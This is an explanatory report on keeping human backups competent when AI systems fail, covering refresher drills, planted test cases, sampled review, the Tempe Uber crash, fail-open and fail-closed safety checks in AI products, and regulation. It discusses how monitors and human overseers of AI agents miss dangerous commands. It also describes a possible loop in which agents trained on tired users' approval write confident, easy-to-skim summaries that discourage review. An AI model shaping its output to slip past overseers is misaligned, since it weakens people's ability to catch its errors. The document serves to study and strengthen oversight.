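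Another trial, *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between practising every three months and every six, and suggests that six may be enough. That fits the small gap between 26% and 21% in the table. But whether practising every six months is enough depends on the standard required, since only about one person in five reached the excellent standard that way.

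CPR is largely a physical skill, unlike most of an analyst's work. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, studied a task closer to the analyst's job, starting up a simulated waste-water plant. They trained engineering students for two hours. A week later, some students had a 30-minute refresher, and in the third week everyone tried the start-up again without help. Each of the three experiments used a different start-up procedure.

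| Refresher in the second week | Mistakes with a fixed order of steps | Mistakes when the steps depended on readings | Mistakes with two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run without help | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Exercises without running the plant | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The figures are percentages of the mistakes a student could have made. On the fixed procedure, the group without a refresher made only 11% of possible mistakes just after training, so a new skill can fade badly within two weeks. Hands-on practice had the best averages in all three experiments, but extra repetition may explain the advantage, because those students started the plant four times with a manual while the test group started it once. When the steps depended on readings, the refresher groups combined did not make significantly fewer mistakes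 than the group without a refresher.

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, also concludes that small refreshers slow the loss of complex thinking skills. Aviation, nuclear power and shipping already require recurrent training, but some other high-risk industries do not. *What should I do now?* tested refreshers in the chemical industry and found that 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergencies after practising in virtual reality.

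*Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (Weinschenk, 2026) advises data centres that are adopting AI to keep running manual drills for staff at every level, but does not say how often. The hospital could start with monthly drills and space them further apart only if the analysts' results hold up. The best interval for CPR practice might not suit the analysts, but yearly drills look too infrequent.

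A drill that begins with an alarm prepares people only for failures that are announced. Before FirstEnergy's operators could respond, they had to realise that their alarms had stopped. In some drills, the hospital should therefore leave the assistant's screen quiet and have a colleague phone to report a problem that the screen doesn't show. These drills can replay traffic from a past night so that the real network stays protected.

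Alternating between work with and without the AI should preserve skill if the unaided work includes real investigation. This is not guaranteed, because the Polish colonoscopy centres used AI only on some days and skill may still have declined there, though the decline is disputed.

### Checking whether people are still looking

The test events described earlier show whether the assistant can raise an alert. A hospital can also test the analyst by staging an intrusion that the assistant appears to have marked as harmless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an employer could respond to a missed case with a break, a change of task or retraining.

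Planted cases might also make checking seem less pointless. While the hospital's assistant is working properly, an analyst who checks the past hour finds a missed threat only once in 2,000 checks. If the hospital plants a case in one hour out of 20, a diligent analyst finds something about once in 20 checks. But about 100 of every 101 finds are staged, so the analyst may start to assume that a real intrusion is another test. The analyst should therefore investigate every find as though it were real, and someone else on duty must know which cases are staged so that nobody disconnects a ward because of a test.

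Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that planted cases can measure attention. It did not examine whether people become more careful when they expect such cases.

Another approach is to send the analyst a random sample of the work that the assistant would normally handle alone. If the analyst reads one randomly chosen hour of traffic in every 20, and the assistant is degraded 5% of the time, the average loss using the earlier figures is 1.25 per check. That is a small loss in return for keeping the analyst familiar with ordinary traffic.

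However, sampling would be a poor way to discover that the assistant had degraded. Even with a degraded assistant, only one check in 125 would find a missed threat, so at this rate finding the first one would take 2,500 hours on average, or more than three months of continuous operation. Sampled review mainly preserves people's understanding and skill, and the hospital still needs test events to find faults in the assistant.

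Conklin and colleagues require sampled review in their 2026 design for cyber defence on a submarine. When the technician is busy, the system could hide or shorten alerts. It could also ask for a full review or, when communications allow, send a case to experts on shore. In quiet periods the technician would review more cases, which is meant to preserve skill.

The paper argues that forced reviews of some hidden cases would make the automation behave less consistently, which should keep people alert. The flight simulation supports this only indirectly, because the software's accuracy varied there, whereas a forced review changes how much work the person does. The paper also doesn't set a sampling rate. Random reviews will sometimes interrupt the technician at the worst moments, but reviews held only in quiet periods can't show how well the technician copes under pressure.

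The design's central claim is that readings the boat already takes can predict when people will review alerts badly. Conklin and colleagues call this a "falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". If the readings don't improve on predictions from the AI's confidence scores, the proposal amounts to sorting alerts by risk.

### Does supervising AI agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Nobody can test an agent in advance on everything it might do, and reviewing only its finished work misses some errors, so a person has to follow it as it acts. That requires attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of the agent's plan. But the more of the task the agent does, the less the person uses these abilities.

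They add that the agent could also get worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign of good work when they train and evaluate AI. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. This loop is plausible, but they present it as a potential risk and do not measure it.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. People do stop reading requests carefully, but studies of colonoscopists have not shown that experts permanently lose skill. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also about people who use AI to do a task, which may affect them differently from supervising AI.

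Their inventory of remedies includes enforced breaks, shorter shifts, grouping related actions for review, and giving supervision to someone who does not benefit from approving the work. The support for the remedies varies:

| Remedy | Purpose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between work with and without AI | Preserves attention and perhaps skill | The 1996 flight simulation, in which people took back one task for ten minutes |
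| Regular practice without AI | Preserves skill | Trials of CPR practice and experiments with a simulated plant |
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Preserves independent judgement | Earlier research on AI advice, which Mitchell and colleagues cite |
| Planting known errors | Measures attention | Experiments that used them to count misses |
| Tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise | Measures attention | New proposal |
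| Tracking whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as its user tires | Detects the feedback loop | New proposal |

Mitchell and colleagues respond to several objections, including that the effects are modest and people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent prompts them to authorise actions partway through a plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. They also point to people's own reports of fading attention and to brain recordings made while people wrote with a language model.

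Neither kind of evidence shows how large the effect on monitoring is, so the objection that the effect is modest may be right. The objection's claim about adaptation is less convincing, because people adapt well when they find out about their mistakes, and an analyst may never learn of a missed threat. The experienced Claude Code users who approved more actions automatically may also have adapted, but to an agent that usually worked.

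A good display can help people take over, as the driving experiment with the beating heart shows, but those drivers already knew how to drive. A display can't replace practice for an analyst who has never investigated an intrusion alone. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better tools to be enough, but they argue that people rarely study explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that no screen can remove the fatigue of a long session.

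The last objection is that AI with goals closer to people's will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes future advances, that current rules already require human oversight, and that training AI on the approval of tired people could make matters worse. But requiring oversight doesn't make it effective. A stronger reply is that many monitoring failures have nothing to do with an AI's goals. An assistant whose goals matched the hospital's exactly would still miss an intruder on Ward 4 if the ward's logs had stopped arriving.

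A more dependable AI would need a human backup less often. Practice without the AI would also be harder to justify, because people would lose more protection during each hour of it.

### What readiness costs

The most obvious drawback of practising on live email without an AI agent is that the analyst loses, for that session, the large gain in speed that Bono measured at Microsoft. Users may also dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, according to early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues, which gives suppliers a reason to leave such features out.

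Checks on attention are also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use records of how long an analyst spends on each review, and how often the analyst overrules the AI, to make decisions about pay or dismissal. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. For example, an analyst who is expected to refuse a certain share of requests can reach it by refusing harmless ones. The hospital could limit the harm by keeping individual results out of appraisals, but managers would then have less power to act on repeated misses.

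The most serious drawback of practising without the AI may be the risk to the people it protects. In the Norwegian study of colonoscopy, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about three fewer patients in every 100 once the software was gone. If losing the software caused that difference, practising without it would have a similar effect. The software did not improve the experienced doctors' results, so their patients might face almost no added risk. Patients treated during practice would bear any such risk so that doctors could treat others better during a future failure.

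People can sometimes practise while the AI is still running. The hospital's assistant could keep reading a ward's events but hide its findings for an hour, then show the analyst anything they had missed. It could still interrupt at once for the most urgent threats. Colonoscopy software could stay silent until the doctor had examined a section of the bowel. This would keep much of the AI's protection, but people who know that the AI will check their work may search less carefully and get less from the practice.

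## Can automatic safeguards replace the person as the backup?

Even a well-practised person may be looking elsewhere when the AI fails. Some designers therefore try to build systems that stop themselves or hand over to a second machine, so that nobody needs to step in. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports their case. The car's designers had left the worst emergencies to a person, and the car warned her only a fifth of a second before the impact.

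### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

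| Time before impact | The software | The employee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Detects an object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
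| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds back its response for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | | Starts to steer |

The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

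Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

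Drivers in takeover experiments needed about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a signal, so an alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would probably have come too late as well. The employee could have helped only by watching the road all along, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But she was streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but according to its records, she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

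She had supervised the car on this route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People in the flight simulation stopped noticing faults under those conditions. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver.

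The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

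Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed the system was meant to protect pedestrians at. Even so, this fairly simple safeguard would probably have done more than a distracted person did. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while Uber's own software was driving.

### Safe states

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can do little further harm even if nobody intervenes. A car can reach one by slowing down and stopping, an email filter by keeping unscanned messages out of the inbox, and an AI agent by holding an action until somebody approves it.

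A system can enter its safe state only after something detects the problem. In Tempe the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, so even a better response would have had little time to work. An assistant that degrades silently is a harder case, because a rule that restricts a ward whenever monitoring fails can't take effect if nothing detects the failure. Safe states therefore depend on the independent checks and test events described earlier.

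### When the safety check is unavailable

Two widely used AI products take opposite approaches when a check cannot run. One is Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that lets companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A separate filter checks what users type and what the model writes for harmful content such as violence or self-harm. Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Content filtering*, said that if the filter was down or too slow, the request would still go through unfiltered. The newer version, *Content filtering overview*, described the same behaviour in April 2026.

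When the filter fails, the service still returns the text, but it reports the failure in an error field with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this field. But the reply also carries the code for a successful request, so a developer who checks only that code will pass the unfiltered text on to users, who can't tell that it wasn't filtered. The field's name also differs slightly between the two versions of the documentation, so a program that looks for the wrong one could miss the error.

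Anthropic's Claude Code mostly fails closed. In its automatic mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code does not run it, according to documentation from November 2026. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop work until the user sends another message. The user sees a faint line, "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer", which replaced a more prominent red error. Because the action has not run, missing this notice does less harm than missing Microsoft's.

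The agent does not stop everything. It can still read files and edit those in its working folder, since these actions normally skip the check. Other parts of the system handle a missing check differently:

| What Claude Code cannot check | What happens |
|---|---|
| A risky action, because the server gives no verdict | The action does not run |
| A risky action, because the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own check | It asks the user, if one is present |
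| The finished work of a helper agent | The main agent gets the work with a note to verify it |

The last row is a labelled form of failing open. OpenAI's Codex also distinguishes an unchecked action from one that its reviewer has judged unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. An agent that treats a timeout as a refusal may abandon a harmless plan when it only needed to try again later.

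A user who is asked to approve commands may be a weak backup. In the test described earlier, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's, so some commands were evidently hard for both. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

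An expert protecting a live system might do much better than those testers. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskier work, which would explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

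### When stopping is dangerous

A programming agent can usually pause for a few minutes without harming anyone, although stopping halfway through a change may leave a system broken. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so when Air France 447's instrument readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly the plane. Waymo's cars could stop during the San Francisco power cut, but some blocked streets that emergency workers needed.

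Braking is also risky if the car behind is too close. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the year and a half before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed unnecessary braking, but Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms.

The hospital's choice depends on what each kind of stop costs. In the earlier figures, a missed threat does 10,000 in damage and an unmonitored hour costs 100 on average. Suppose disconnecting the whole network costs 5,000 an hour in delayed care, while blocking only outside logins costs 20 an hour and prevents half the threats.

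| Response while the assistant is down | Cost of the restriction per hour | Average damage per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything running | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Block logins from outside | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Disconnect the network | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The partial restriction carries the least expected harm, and the hospital could apply it automatically. Disconnecting everything carries less expected harm than leaving everything running only if the chance of an attack in that hour is above one in two. An analyst who already has evidence of an intruder might reasonably judge the chance to be that high.

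Attackers can exploit either policy. If the network stays open when the assistant crashes, an intruder has a reason to crash it before breaking in. If the network shuts down instead, anyone who can crash the assistant can also take the hospital's systems offline. The chance of an attack just after an unexplained crash may therefore be much higher than one in 100.

### A second AI as backup

The hospital could avoid this choice by having a second AI take over when the first fails. Suppose it buys assistants from two suppliers, and each assistant is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down for 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, but any shared cause of failure quickly increases that time.

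| Share of each assistant's downtime that has a common cause | Time both are down each year |
|---|---|
| None | About 53 minutes |
| 5% | About 5 hours |
| Half | About 44 hours |
| All | About 88 hours |

A buyer can't use the two suppliers' separate reliability figures to work out which row applies, because the suppliers may rent computers in the same data centre or use the same network company, perhaps without telling their customers.

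OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times. Anthropic reported a rise in errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and a fix at 9:16. OpenAI said its problems began at about 7:43 and marked them resolved at 9:15. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported a fix at 10:05.

SpaceX confirmed that an outage at its data centre in Memphis had affected Grok, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". In May, Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. The Grok and Claude outages therefore probably had the same cause, but ITPro reports no confirmation from Anthropic.

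The link to OpenAI is much weaker. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed a "routing error", and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, whose services many AI companies use, reported no outages. Some people on social media suggested that Grok and Claude users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Anthropic's, which is consistent with either that explanation or coincidence.

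A hospital with one assistant built on Claude and a backup built on ChatGPT could have had trouble with both for about an hour and a half that morning. That is longer than the 53 minutes of overlap expected in a whole year if the failures were unrelated. But the companies reported errors rather than a complete shutdown, so some requests may still have gone through.

Even if the overload theory is wrong about that morning, it describes a real weakness in using a second supplier. If two services of equal size each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, the other would need 140% of its capacity to serve everyone. The backup would be overloaded just when the hospital switched to it, unless the hospital had paid for reserved capacity.

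Outages seem to be getting more common, but the best-known count is hard to interpret. Ookla, which measures internet services, analysed problems Americans reported on its website Downdetector. The company counted 6 major disruption days on leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). A day counts as a major disruption if a service gets more than ten times its normal number of reports.

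The 51 combines 39 for Claude, 7 for Gemini, 3 for Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT. Two services that fail on the same day count twice, so the total does not show how often a backup would have failed along with the main service. It also measures complaints rather than hours of downtime. A fast-growing service can collect more complaints because it has more users, depending on how Ookla calculates a normal day.

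Any weakness in the data also affects a second AI. If Ward 4's logs stop arriving, both assistants will miss an intruder there. A simpler backup, such as a device on the ward that blocks unusual logins by a fixed rule, may be more independent. It would catch fewer kinds of attack than an AI, but it could keep working during a fault at a distant data centre.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires both human oversight and technical safeguards for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they malfunction, override their output and halt them in a safe state. Article 15 requires the systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this but does not make them compulsory.

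These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The hospital's assistant might never have to comply, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its category of safety components. The software that marks growths during a colonoscopy is more likely to be covered, because it is a medical device.

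Article 14 leaves it to human overseers to avoid relying too much on the system. Suppliers must help them stay aware of this risk, but research on automation bias suggests that awareness alone does little to prevent it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither requirement specifies a response time, how often overseers should practise without the AI, or how to test whether they are paying attention.

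UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping, is much more specific. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. If nobody takes over during the ten-second warning, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 120 kilometres an hour, it would travel about 330 metres during the warning and another 140 while braking. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, which Uber's software did not do in Tempe.

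The regulation still relies on a driver who can understand the traffic within about ten seconds. It also allows the car to stop in its own lane, where a person has to decide whether to drive on or get everyone out.
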